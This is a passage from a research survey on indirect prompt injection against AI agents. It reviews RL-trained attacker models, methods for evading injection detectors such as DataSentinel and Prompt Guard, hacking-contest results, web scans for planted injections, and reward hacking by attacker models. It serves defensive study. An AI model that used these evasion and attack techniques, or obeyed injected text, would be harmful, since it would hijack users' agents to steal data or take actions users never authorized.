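or about 21 of the 91. This is only an estimate, because the two rates alone are compatible with anything from 0 to 0.385. It is a plausible one, however. In Biswas's full set of 210 injections, with the same detector and target model, missed and caught injections succeeded about equally often (41% and 45%), which is close to independence. Measured joint success there was 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.29.

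On this estimate, rewriting reduced the number of working attacks by about a third, even though it made the detector almost useless. The evidence for a loss is not strong, because the interval for joint success after rewriting extends up to 0.231, but there is no sign of a gain on average.

An average can hide gains on particular kinds of attack. Biswas reports that the rewriting was best at producing working, undetected injections in the most dangerous category. This would make sense if that category contains the harmful wording that the larger Prompt Guard 2 mainly reacts to, since there would then be more for a paraphrase to disguise.

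An attacker who tested both versions of each injection could also keep the originals that already passed and worked, and use a paraphrase only where it did better. If 21 originals and 14 paraphrases passed and worked, combining them would give between 21 and 35 successes, depending on the overlap. This requires trying the texts on the target model or a good substitute, which Biswas's program did not do when it chose among paraphrases.

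The same conflict appears in attacks on agent skills, which are packages of instructions and files that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. *Surviving the Router* (Najjar, Scionis and colleagues, 2026) studied malicious skills that had to get past a router, a program that ranks the available skills by relevance. The router is an obstacle similar to an injection detector, though it does not screen for injections. An attack counts as successful only if the router ranks the malicious skill first among about 2,000 others and the agent then runs the skill's hidden script.

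An earlier attack, SkillJect, was not designed to influence the router. Its skills ranked first for 11.0% of tasks, and the whole attack succeeded for 10.0%, so the agent ran the script about nine times out of ten when the skill ranked first. That figure is approximate, because in a few of the study's detailed results SkillJect succeeds slightly more often than it ranks first, which should be impossible by definition. Najjar and colleagues wrote a program, CORSA, whose skills ranked first for 32.3% of tasks and succeeded for 22.0%, or about two-thirds of the time when they ranked first. CORSA's skills worked less often once selected, but the attack succeeded more often overall because the router selected them much more often.

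CORSA rewrites a skill in two stages. In the first, the program is rewarded only when the skill ranks first. In the second, the reward for each task is

reward = (ranks first) × (script runs)

where each factor is 0 or 1. This is joint success itself, with no weights to choose. Using it from the start would give the program little to work with, because early attempts rarely succeed at both steps, so the first stage provides a better starting point. A version that optimized both goals together from the beginning did worse, particularly on overall attack success.

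Najjar and colleagues then added a reward for how naturally the malicious text blended into the skill. The router ranked the skills first more often, but the script was less likely to run, and overall attack success fell. The agent also completed slightly fewer of the users' own tasks.

Getting past the router did not help CORSA's packages much against skill scanners, which inspect complete packages for malicious content. The researchers ran two scanners on 24 CORSA packages that all carried the same hidden script. The best combination of scanner and language model caught 19 of them and 7 of 8 SkillJect packages, and it flagged 4.2% of benign packages. CORSA had optimized its skills for the router without using any scanner's output, so the optimization did not target scanner evasion. Both scanners missed every malicious package when they ran without a language model.

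### Feedback from the target model

Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo's rewriting model more information about the detector, telling it whether the filter had removed an injection or the agent had ignored it, and providing PIGuard's scores. Success against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, or from about 109 cases to 91. They found that the model, when told that the filter was stopping its injections, wrote milder ones that passed the filter but were less effective at instructing the agent.

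The difference is modest and comes from one run of each version, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the results of the other two studies. It doesn't contradict the strong results of Nasr and colleagues, whose program also received detector scores. A search with up to 800 queries has time to recover from a series of texts that are too mild, but one with six rounds may not.

Evading the detector and controlling the target model often conflict because both depend on the same words. A direct command makes the target model more likely to comply, but it also makes the detector more likely to flag the text. Softening the command reduces both effects. A program that receives only the detector's score can keep softening the text after it passes, and may remove the part that made the injection work.

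Feedback from the target model shows whether the program has changed an injection so much that it no longer works. The program can then choose a text that barely passes the detector but usually works over one that passes easily and does nothing. When Ma and colleagues showed AutoDojo which user requests an injection had worked for, and not just how many, success against PIGuard on the travel tasks rose from 8.6% to 15.7%. Success across all the tasks also rose with more rounds, from 26.0% after two to 30.8% after twelve, with most of the late improvement again on the travel tasks.

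The attacker gives up little to evade detection when the injection doesn't need to look like an instruction. In one of AutoDojo's test cases, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. PIGuard removed most of the handwritten injection from the bill, and the attack failed. The rewritten version looked like a bill with the attacker's account as the payee. PIGuard passed it unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker because the user had asked it to pay the bill.

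Ma and colleagues sorted the users' requests by how much they left to outside text. Some requests specified everything, some named an action but left details such as the payee to a document, and some left even the action open, as when a user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list. On GPT-4o-mini, rewritten injections got past PIGuard and worked in 17.3% of cases when the request was fully specified and 54.2% when the action was left open. For ProtectAI, the figures were 3.9% and 45.8%.

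The open-choice figures come from only 24 attack cases across four user requests. In the larger AgentDyn collection, the software and shopping tasks showed the same pattern, but the everyday assistance tasks did not. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agent took similar steps for every kind of request in that group and so encountered about the same number of injections.

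## Attacker models trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning updates the language model that writes the injections, whereas the rewriting searches described so far leave it unchanged. The attacker model writes injections, a program tries them on the target model, and training adjusts the attacker model's weights to make wordings like the successful ones more probable. After training, the attacker model can write injections for goals absent from its training, without further feedback.

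The attacker pays most of the cost in advance. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, counted the queries that different attacks made to a defended target model. Their trained attacker needed 15,000 queries in training and then 10 for each new case, because they let it write ten injections per case. TAP, a search that starts afresh each time, needed 48.3 queries per case on average. For *n* cases, training is cheaper if

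15,000 + 10n < 48.3n

or from 392 cases upward. Someone attacking a single assistant would do better to search, provided that the search works. TAP succeeded in only 11% of these cases, while a single injection from the trained attacker succeeded 87% of the time.

### Sparse rewards

The attacks in this section use group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each goal, the attacker model writes a group of injections, and each receives a reward *r*, usually 1 if the target model carries it out and 0 otherwise. The program then computes an advantage for each injection:

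Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training raises the probability of tokens in injections with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in injections with a negative advantage. The standard method also limits the size of each update and penalizes the model for drifting far from its original behavior.

Suppose the attacker model writes eight versions of the gardening club's tulip request and one works. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful version has an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. When only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, more than 99% of groups contain no success. A defense that blocks nearly every attack therefore also stops the training, unless the attacker finds another source of feedback.

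### RL-Hammer

In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker, RL-Hammer, from the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. RL-Hammer receives only the attacker's goal and rewrites it as an injection. The main tests used InjecAgent, where the agent has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to call. The injection earned a reward only if the agent called the attacker's tool with the correct parameters.

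Attackers trained with plain GRPO reached about 60% success against an undefended Llama model but stayed near zero against models trained to resist injections. RL-Hammer, by Wen and colleagues, therefore trains the attacker against an easy and a hard target model at once, with partial reward for success on only one. Some wordings that first succeed on the easy model also work on the hard one, so the attacker can learn from those successes. Training on the easy model first and then switching did not help, because the attacker had already settled on wordings that worked only on the easy model. RL-Hammer also removes the penalty for drifting from the attacker's original model.

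On 100 unseen goals, RL-Hammer succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o, 92% against GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 83% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 77% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 72% against GPT-5. The paper's text states a success rate of at least 80% on every target, but its reported rates for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 are lower. No simpler attack in the comparison exceeded 5% on any of these models.

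Each of those figures comes from testing an attacker on the same model it was trained against, and success on other models varied widely. The attacker trained against GPT-4o succeeded 56% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1% on GPT-5 and never on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training also takes about 99,000 attempts on each target model (310 goals, eight attempts per goal and 40 passes through the data), and Wen and colleagues note that a provider might notice and ban the account.

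AgentDojo gives the agent many more tools, and the success rate there fell to 51% on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those rates are high given that the two models completed the attacker's action only 63% and 40% of the time when the user directly asked for it.

### RL-Hammer and detectors

In the main experiment, the attacker's reward did not include any detector's score. Wen and colleagues then ran four detectors on the resulting injections, and trained another attacker whose reward included a GPT-4o-mini judge's score. The table shows how often each detector flagged the injections, and how often the injections worked on a target model that appears to be the undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

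| Injection | Perplexity filter | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | ProtectAI | Judge | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% | 0% | 23% | 31% | 31% |
| Request with an order to ignore earlier instructions | 0% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 46% |
| GCG | 85% | 80% | 100% | 99% | 32% |
| RL-Hammer | 0% | 16% | 17% | 85% | 100% |
| RL-Hammer, judge's score in reward | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97% |

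Every injection from the first RL-Hammer attacker worked, so each one that a detector missed was a joint success. If attack success and detection were measured on the same injections, joint success was 84% with Prompt Guard 2, 83% with ProtectAI and 15% with the judge. Adding the judge's score to the reward raised joint success to 97% with every detector, although the attacker had trained against only the judge.

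The judge's instructions made its task harder than necessary. They described the text as a user's prompt and required the judge to pass reasonable requests, even ones phrased as direct commands. The attacker only had to write something a user might plausibly ask for, such as removing an allergy from a patient's health record. The study also gives no false-positive rates, so it does not show how much the detectors' false alarms would disrupt ordinary use.

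The reward did not measure fluency either. Wen and colleagues read the injections and judged them readable, citing as support that the perplexity filter flagged none of them. The filter also passed both kinds of handwritten injection, so its result shows only that the text was not GCG-style gibberish. The attacker began as a model that writes ordinary prose, and in most runs it kept doing so without the penalty for drifting.

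When the researchers did not require the attacker to mark where its injection began and ended, its outputs grew very long, repeated the same request dozens of times and sometimes turned into random tokens. Even with the required format, a trained attacker tended to put the same opening and closing sentences around every goal. A person could copy those sentences to write injections without the model, and a defender could add them to a detector's training data, though another training run may produce different ones.

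### PISmith and AutoInject

PISmith addresses sparse rewards without an easy target model by giving successes extra weight when few attempts succeed. In the tulip example, its formula would multiply the successful version's advantage by four, from 2.65 to 10.6. PISmith also rewards variety when the attacker's outputs become too uniform, because an attacker that has memorized one successful wording stops finding others. Yin and colleagues had to cap this bonus because too much of it made the text incoherent.

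The attacker model had 4 billion parameters. It was trained on 100 question-answering examples and tested on 13 sets of tasks, including document search and long reports. The target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted data. Single injections succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer and 5% for plain GRPO. However, the attacker saw the user's request and the surrounding document, and its prompt included a general line of persuasion to try. An attacker who plants text on a web page usually can't see the user's request.

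The attacker was rewarded only when its attack succeeded with the defense in place. A detector therefore affected training only by blocking injections, and the attacker was not given the detector's score. The table gives joint success for three detectors in front of Qwen3-4B, an undefended open model, along with utility without an attack.

| Detector | Utility | Plain request | PISmith, one attempt | PISmith, ten attempts |
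|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 63% | 92% | 100% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 27% | 82% | 92% |
| Prompt Guard | 66% | 30% | 89% | 96% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 26% | 52% | 63% |

PIGuard and Prompt Guard stopped more than half of the plain requests that would otherwise have worked, but barely reduced PISmith's success. PIGuard lowered utility by only two points here, although it roughly halved an agent's utility in the AgentDojo search by Nasr and colleagues. This is presumably because the documents in these tasks look less like attacks than an agent's tool outputs do. Yin and colleagues did not measure perplexity or fluency.

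*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes AutoInject, which is closer to a search. It trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately for each pair of user task and attacker goal, using at most 260 queries, so each new pair requires more training and queries unless the attacker reuses earlier results. The model writes a suffix of up to 30 tokens, which the program appends to a fixed handwritten injection.

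The program prompts GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each new suffix looks more likely to succeed than the best one so far. The judge's probability for "yes" becomes part of the reward, along with success on the attacker's task and on the user's own. Two failures can then receive different rewards, so the attacker can learn even from a group in which every suffix failed. The weight of this comparison falls during training.

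AutoInject succeeded on 58% of AgentDojo cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11% with GPT-5-nano, while the best handwritten templates succeeded on 24% and 2%. The templates apparently had one attempt per case. A version that sampled suffixes and kept the best, without training or comparisons, shows how much repeated attempts contribute. On the banking tasks, this version reached 91% on GPT-4.1-nano, close to the full program's 98%. On the more resistant GPT-5-nano, it reached 17%, against 37% for the full program, so training helped more where success was rare.

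Chen and colleagues also report that agents often completed more of the users' tasks under attack than without an attack, in one instance 98.5% instead of 75%. The researchers attribute this to the reward for completing the user's task. The scoring probably contributes too, because it covers many attempts on each case. If any attack on a case succeeded, the user's task counts as completed only if at least one of the successful attempts also completed it. If no attack succeeded, the task counts if the agent completed it.

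The main experiments measured neither perplexity nor detection by a dedicated injection detector. One model was accessible only through a service that added Amazon's content filter, but the study did not test the filter separately. Some suffixes were not fluent. One recurring type consisted of unrelated words around a Latin spelling of "hallelujah", and the best of these worked on 70 of 949 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chen and colleagues suspect that the attacker picked up the pattern from examples in its prompt. A perplexity filter with a short window might catch such a suffix.

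### DataSentinel's secret key

DataSentinel was designed to withstand attackers who adapt. It builds on known-answer detection, in which the system tells a separate language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the reply lacks the key, something in the text has probably diverted the model, so the system flags it. If the model had responded to the gardening club's message by praising tulips instead of repeating the key, the system would have detected the injection.

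*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) trains the detection model to be more vulnerable to injections, because a model that is easily diverted omits the key from its output more reliably. Training alternates between two steps. One step simulates an attacker who uses gradients to adjust injections so that they evade the current detection model and still redirect the target model, the same joint objective as in the full-access experiments. The other step updates the detection model to catch those injections and pass clean text. The attacker knows everything except the key, which the defender draws at random.

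In tests with seven user tasks, nine injected tasks and nine existing attacks, the detector's false-positive rate was close to zero. Its false-negative rate was also near zero for several attacks and at most 7% for the rest. It remained highly effective against three adaptive attacks, but Liu and colleagues report an exception. If the attacker wants the model to do the same kind of task as the user does, but with a wrong answer, as in spam detection, the injection needs no new instruction and is harder to detect.

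Nasr and colleagues attacked the detector DataSentinel with an attacker model trained by GRPO. They took two tasks from DataSentinel's test suite, judging the sentiment of a text and deciding whether it is spam. The target model had instructions to do one, and the attacker had to write a prefix that made it do the other. The reward was the target model's accuracy on the attacker's task. Accuracy exceeded 80% in both directions, about what an undefended model achieves, and the prefix got past the detector in every case.

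One successful prefix presented the switch as a clarification, describing spam detection as the main task and sentiment as a clue to the answer. The reply is still a one-word label, and Nasr and colleagues argue that such redefinitions could be very hard to detect. The exception that Liu and colleagues stated does not cover this attack, because the two tasks differ. Most likely, the training prepared the detector for injections its simulated attacker could find, and a language model found others.

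This attack was tested on only two classification tasks, and Yin and colleagues note that its details and code are not fully public. Their own results still support its reported success. Plain requests passed DataSentinel and worked in 26% of their cases, so the detector missed at least 26%, far above the 7% maximum in its original tests. DataSentinel also prevented the target model from completing about a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, which is hard to reconcile with a false-positive rate near zero on such documents. DataFlip, an independent attack on secret-key detectors, also evaded detection while still redirecting the target model.

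### Reward hacking

Training reinforces whatever gets a high reward, including outputs that are scored highly by mistake. Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

This happened when RL-Hammer added rewards for low similarity between injections, measured in several ways, to make them more varied. The attacker changed capital letters and shuffled phrases when the measure compared wording, and put an irrelevant question in front of the same injection when it compared meaning. An automatic judge rated 96% of pairs as the same strategy before this training and only 1% after training with the meaning-based measure, but people who read the injections found that the strategy had hardly changed. A detector trained on thousands of these injections would therefore learn to recognize little more than one attack.

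The same problem can inflate success rates when a language model decides whether an attack worked. Suppose the assistant's summary mentions that the gardening club asked for a compliment to tulips. A careless judge might count this mention as a compliment, and training would then favor injections that the assistant reports instead of obeying. Nasr and colleagues warn that such judges are vulnerable to deliberate deception and reward hacking.

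Judging errors matter more when an attacker is allowed several attempts. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes, ten failed attempts on a case produce at least one false success about 10% of the time. Training could raise this rate further by reinforcing attacks that mislead the judge. PISmith's results on the 13 sets of text tasks depend on verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, and Yin and colleagues describe no manual check. Judging errors would affect its single-attempt results less than its ten-attempt results. They are even less of a concern in the InjecAgent and AgentDojo agent tests, where a program checks the tool call or its effects.

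Reward hacking can also make an attack look weaker than it could be. When Wen and colleagues gave a small separate reward for correct formatting, the attacker learned to format its output correctly and largely stopped trying to redirect the target model.

### Target models that resist better

By late 2026, some target models withstood RL-Hammer much better than those in the original study. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified the target model to draw less on untrusted text when it follows instructions. The operator labels each part of the input as trusted or untrusted, and every attention head learns a factor between 0 and 1 that scales its attention to each kind. If a head would otherwise give equal weight to the user's request and an injection, a factor of 0.1 on the injection leaves about 91% of its attention on the request. Other heads can still read the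 untrusted text, so the model can summarize it.

The researchers trained several RL-Hammer attackers and tested each on every version of the target model. The table shows the highest success rate any attacker reached on InjecAgent.

| Target model | No added defense | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

Sparse rewards may partly explain these low rates. The attacker trained on the protected GPT-OSS model succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, compared with 80.2% for the one trained on the SecAlign version, and was the weaker attacker even against the model it had trained on. Shilov and colleagues suggest that a lack of feedback is a likely reason. A method designed for rare successes, such as PISmith's, would be a more demanding test.

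Successful injections against the protected model exist. An attack with full access to its weights reached 50% success on both AgentDojo and InjecAgent, using about three times the computation it needed without the defense. It optimized 120-token suffixes, some of which a perplexity filter might catch.

The same study trained an attacker against GPT-5.6-Luna, a commercial OpenAI model, and reached 36%, half of RL-Hammer's 72% against GPT-5 a year earlier. The training setups differed, so the comparison is rough. Part of the drop may come from training models to resist such attackers. According to Yin and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 with the help of GPT-Red, an attacker model that learned alongside a group of defending models. The attacker earned rewards for successful injections, and the defenders earned them for resisting injections and finishing their original tasks. OpenAI reports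 that GPT-5.6 had several times fewer failures than the previous model on its hardest test of direct injections, with no measurable loss of general ability.

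## Public competitions and injections found on live websites

People also write injections by hand, without the search and training programs described so far. Contest results show how well these injections evade detectors, and scans of public web pages find some of the injections people publish outside of tests.

### A contest with hidden detectors

Alongside their automated search, Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo tasks and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. For each of five defenses, including Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI, the organizers chose one user task and one injected task and offered the pair with and without the defense. Participants did not know the models' names or that a defense might be present. For some of the models, the table gives the share of submissions that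 succeeded.

| Detector | Agent's model | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Grok 4 | 1.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| ProtectAI | Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 12.8% | 32.5% |
| ProtectAI | Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.1% | 8.0% |

The rate was higher with Prompt Guard 2 than without it on five of six models, and higher with ProtectAI on four of six. The higher rates must come mainly from differences in what people submitted. A detector can only block text, so a given injection should work no more often with the detector than without it, apart from chance variation in the agent's behavior.

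Nasr and colleagues do not explain the difference, but their scoring rules may be one cause. A successful injection earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and the shortest on each challenge won $200. Anyone with a working injection therefore had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, each of which could count as another success.

Suppose participants send 100 texts to the undefended agent and 9 work. They try those 9 on the version with a detector, which blocks 3. They also submit 6 shortened versions that work and 35 new texts that fail. The success rate rises from 9% to 24% (12 of 50), even though the detector blocked a third of the texts that had worked before.

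Differences in skill and effort can also change the success rate per submission. Nasr and colleagues warn that most submissions may come from beginners or from people who send attempts in bulk, perhaps with a script. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with spotlighting, which marks untrusted text but blocks nothing. To measure a detector's effect, the organizers would have to run the same texts with and without it.

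The contest is better evidence that people can get past these detectors at all. Participants produced hundreds of successful injections without knowing that detectors were in place. However, they could watch the agent work, which someone who emails a stranger's assistant cannot do.

### Submissions and teams in LLMail-Inject

In the first phase of Abdelnabi and colleagues' email contest, from December 2024 to February 2025, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions. To succeed, an injection had to reach the assistant, pass any detector, and make the assistant send an email with the right content to the right address. The organizers also recorded what the model did with submissions that a detector had flagged.

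| Stage | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the assistant | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Triggered the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Also had the right address | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| Also had the right content | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Fewer than 1% of all submissions succeeded completely. Of the roughly 24,400 that made the assistant send exactly the right email, detectors flagged 88%.

The unflagged group presumably includes submissions that never faced a detector. The 40 challenges combined four email setups, two models and five defenses, and one of the defenses was spotlighting alone, so eight challenges had no detector. The smaller model, Phi-3, almost never carried out an injection when spotlighting was applied to a long set of emails. This lowers the unflagged group's success rate and may account for part of the gap that the organizers attribute to a trade-off between evasion and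 control.

Abdelnabi and colleagues avoid the problem of repeated submissions by also reporting what share of the teams that tried each challenge eventually solved it. The table gives this share for GPT-4o-mini in the hardest setup, where the injection had to extract a figure from another email. The last column gives the average number of attempts successful teams made before their first success, over all setups.

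| Defense | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield, Microsoft's trained detector | 60% | 89 |
| TaskTracker probe | 44% | 159 |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 |
| All defenses together | 17% | – |

Teams' results varied widely around the averages, but the detectors ranked in the same order on both measures. They also ranked in that order when the organizers later ran each one on 25,323 first-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool. Prompt Shield caught 60%, the original TaskTracker 76% and the judge 99.4%.

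Almost a third of the teams could succeed despite the judge's detection rate because most of the replayed attacks came from challenges with other defenses, so the rate mostly reflects a fixed set of attacks that weren't adapted to the judge. A team also needed only one success and could try as often as it liked. Simon Willison, who writes about software security, made this objection to Google's work on injection filters in 2025. He considers a filter that catches 99% of attacks effectively worthless, because an attacker needs only one success to steal private data.

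The contest supports Willison's point for attackers who can keep trying. It also shows that the choice of detector matters, since attackers needed almost six times as many attempts to get past the judge as to get past Prompt Shield. That difference matters less if an attacker can practice on a copy of the system.

For the second phase, the organizers strengthened several defenses and added a list that blocked close variants of earlier attacks. Nobody got past all the defenses combined on GPT-4o-mini. The organizers made too many changes at once to tell which ones helped. The original version of Prompt Shield caught only 43% of the second phase's successful tool calls, which suggests that the attacks had also become harder for it to detect.

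The top teams often imitated the special markers that separate turns in a conversation, and some used several languages or disguised characters. Others wrote fluent, ordinary messages, including one successful email that reads like a note from a harried colleague who asks the recipient to send a confirmation and promises pizza in return. Because real emails also contain instructions, Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that a detector consider whom an instruction addresses and whether it fits the user's request.

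### Repeated templates in a model contest

A larger share of submissions succeeded in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which compared models rather than detectors. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organizers have repeated the contest, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

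One participant built 63 successful attacks on a single template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, the template worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. A detector could probably learn to recognize it, but blocking all 63 attacks would show little about how well the detector blocks attacks written by other people. Dziemian and colleagues also warn that the rates do not measure security in everyday use, because participants chose their own targets and knew the conversation and the exact action required.

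### Injections on public web pages

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The search covered about half of the October 2025 collection, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. The researchers considered trained detectors and perplexity filters too computationally demanding for so much text, so they looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. The phrases came from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, and the researchers added variants with different verbs and nouns.

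A match could also come from a tutorial or a news article about prompt injection. Reviewers therefore checked the 27,860 matches, partly in groups of similar cases, and confirmed 12,075 as injections. These appeared on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about 8 per million pages and 11 per million hosts. The researchers found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet servers, but did not use these to estimate how common injections are.

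Of the 15,387 injections from all three sources, 99% were direct attempts to replace the model's task. About 43% also used language typical of jailbreaks. The wording was highly repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that injections usually rely on direct override rather than subtle persuasion.

Few of these texts resemble the data-theft attacks that contests simulate. More than half were meant to disrupt an AI system, mostly by asking it for random or endlessly repeated output. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from using personal information or copyrighted content, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets such as a system prompt. In the Common Crawl data, site operators themselves had placed about 81% of the injections. An operator who wants to annoy a data scraper has little reason to spend hours refining the wording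 to evade a detector.

The injections also had little effect in a controlled test. The researchers gave 100 of them to 13 models in four page formats and asked the models to summarize each page. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models were the most vulnerable, following the injection in 8% of runs when they received only the page's plain text. The average is low partly because some models failed on long inputs, producing no usable answer when they received a page's full code.

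### What a phrase search misses

The 99% figure for direct overrides depends heavily on the search method. Many of the search phrases were themselves commands to discard earlier instructions, so a page that contained one was very likely to be classified as an override. The gardening club's request to compliment tulips probably wouldn't match any phrase on the list.

Let *f* be the true share of fluent injections among all injections, and let *s*_F and *s*_B be the chances that the search finds a fluent one and a blunt one. The share of fluent injections in the data is then

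observed share = f · s_F / [f · s_F + (1 − f) · s_B]

Suppose half of all injections are fluent, and the search finds 1% of those and 90% of the blunt ones. Fluent injections would then make up about 1.1% of the data. If the search found both kinds equally well, the same 1.1% would mean that fluent injections were that rare. We can't tell from the survey which case is true because nobody knows *s*_F.

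Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a lower bound and state that their search may miss implicit, disguised, non-English or previously unseen injections. Their data come from a web archive, so they also exclude private email and most pages behind a login. Reviewing a random sample of pages would avoid the dependence on known phrases, but at 8 affected pages per million, reviewers would have to read about 1.25 million pages to expect to find ten affected ones.

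Google's security researchers ran a similar scan, drawing on two to three billion crawled pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers searched for known patterns, then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false matches. Google reports an overwhelming number of false matches, many of them from research papers and educational posts.

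Google's scan found pranks, attempts to influence search results and a small number of attempts to steal data. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying it did not see significant amounts of advanced attacks, such as the data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025. Because a pattern search can look for known texts, this is reasonable evidence that few people had copied those prompts onto public pages, but much weaker evidence about new, fluent injections. The scan also left out social media, which Google reserved for a separate study.

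### Developers' statements about deployed products

OpenAI's account of real attacks differs from the web surveys. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that, in the company's experience, the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering. Both accounts can be true, since the most effective attacks may be a small minority of all attempts. OpenAI's statement summarizes one company's experience rather than a count that others can check.

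Much of the other public evidence about products concerns weaknesses rather than known attacks on users. Fortune (2025) describes how security researchers manipulated OpenAI's Atlas browser with a few words hidden in a Google Doc. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that Microsoft issued a security notice, CVE-2025-32711, for an email-based injection against its Copilot assistant. Both show that an attack was possible, but neither alone shows that a criminal used it.

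The companies don't claim that a filter will solve prompt injection. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) likewise describes it as a problem that developers can't solve once and leave behind. Microsoft's researchers led the email contest in which the company's own production classifier was the weakest detector.

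Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommend using detectors only as one component of a wider defense. They consider detectors easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated attacks. Their recommendation is not an official position of their employers.

OpenAI also advises users to take precautions that limit what an undetected injection can do. According to The Decoder, the company recommends keeping the agent logged out of accounts where possible, checking its requests for confirmation, and giving it specific instructions instead of broad permission to act on whatever is in the inbox.

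Like the web surveys, a company can't count the real injections its classifier misses by looking only at the ones it catches. It needs another source, such as user reports or records of unexpected tool calls. User reports are likely to be incomplete. In most scenarios of the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply showed no sign of it, and participants managed this thousands of times.

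## Theoretical limits of detection and their consequences for defense

The misses described so far are those of particular detectors, and better training may remove some of them. Others may persist in any detector that reads only the text, because the text alone does not always determine whether an instruction is an injection.

### Context that the text leaves out

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) gives the example of a document containing an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. The agent should treat the instruction as content if the user asked for a summary, but as a legitimate command if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. The sender matters too, since a request for financial details may be routine from a colleague but an attack from a stranger.

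A detector that reads only the document has to treat a given sentence the same way whether it is legitimate or hostile. If it flags a share *f* of such sentences, its false-positive rate on the legitimate ones is *f* and its false-negative rate on the hostile ones is 1 − *f*, so the two rates add up to 100% at any threshold. According to *PIShield* (2025), which describes a detector of instructions in untrusted data, legitimate instructions in that data can cause false positives, and the line between legitimate and hostile instructions is often ambiguous.

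*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested detectors on 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One version falsely claimed that the assistant already had authorization to act, and the other made a neutral request. Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 barely distinguished the two versions, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.43 and 0.59.

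Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 to find explicit overrides, and neither version contains one, so this is a hard test for it. The false claim mattered less than the user's request. When the user had authorized only reading, the assistant should not have replied to either version, but Llama-3.3-70B sent an email in 54.0% of cases with the false claim and 49.8% without it.

### Showing the detector the task and the source

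Developers can give a detector the missing information. The monitor in *AgentWatcher* (2026) receives the user's task, the untrusted text and the agent's response. In *AlignSentinel* (2026), Jia, Wang and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish instructions that conflict with the user's task, instructions that support it (such as a grammar tool's advice to simplify long sentences) and text without instructions. That detector's input is the target model's attention from each token of the outside text to each token of the user's request.

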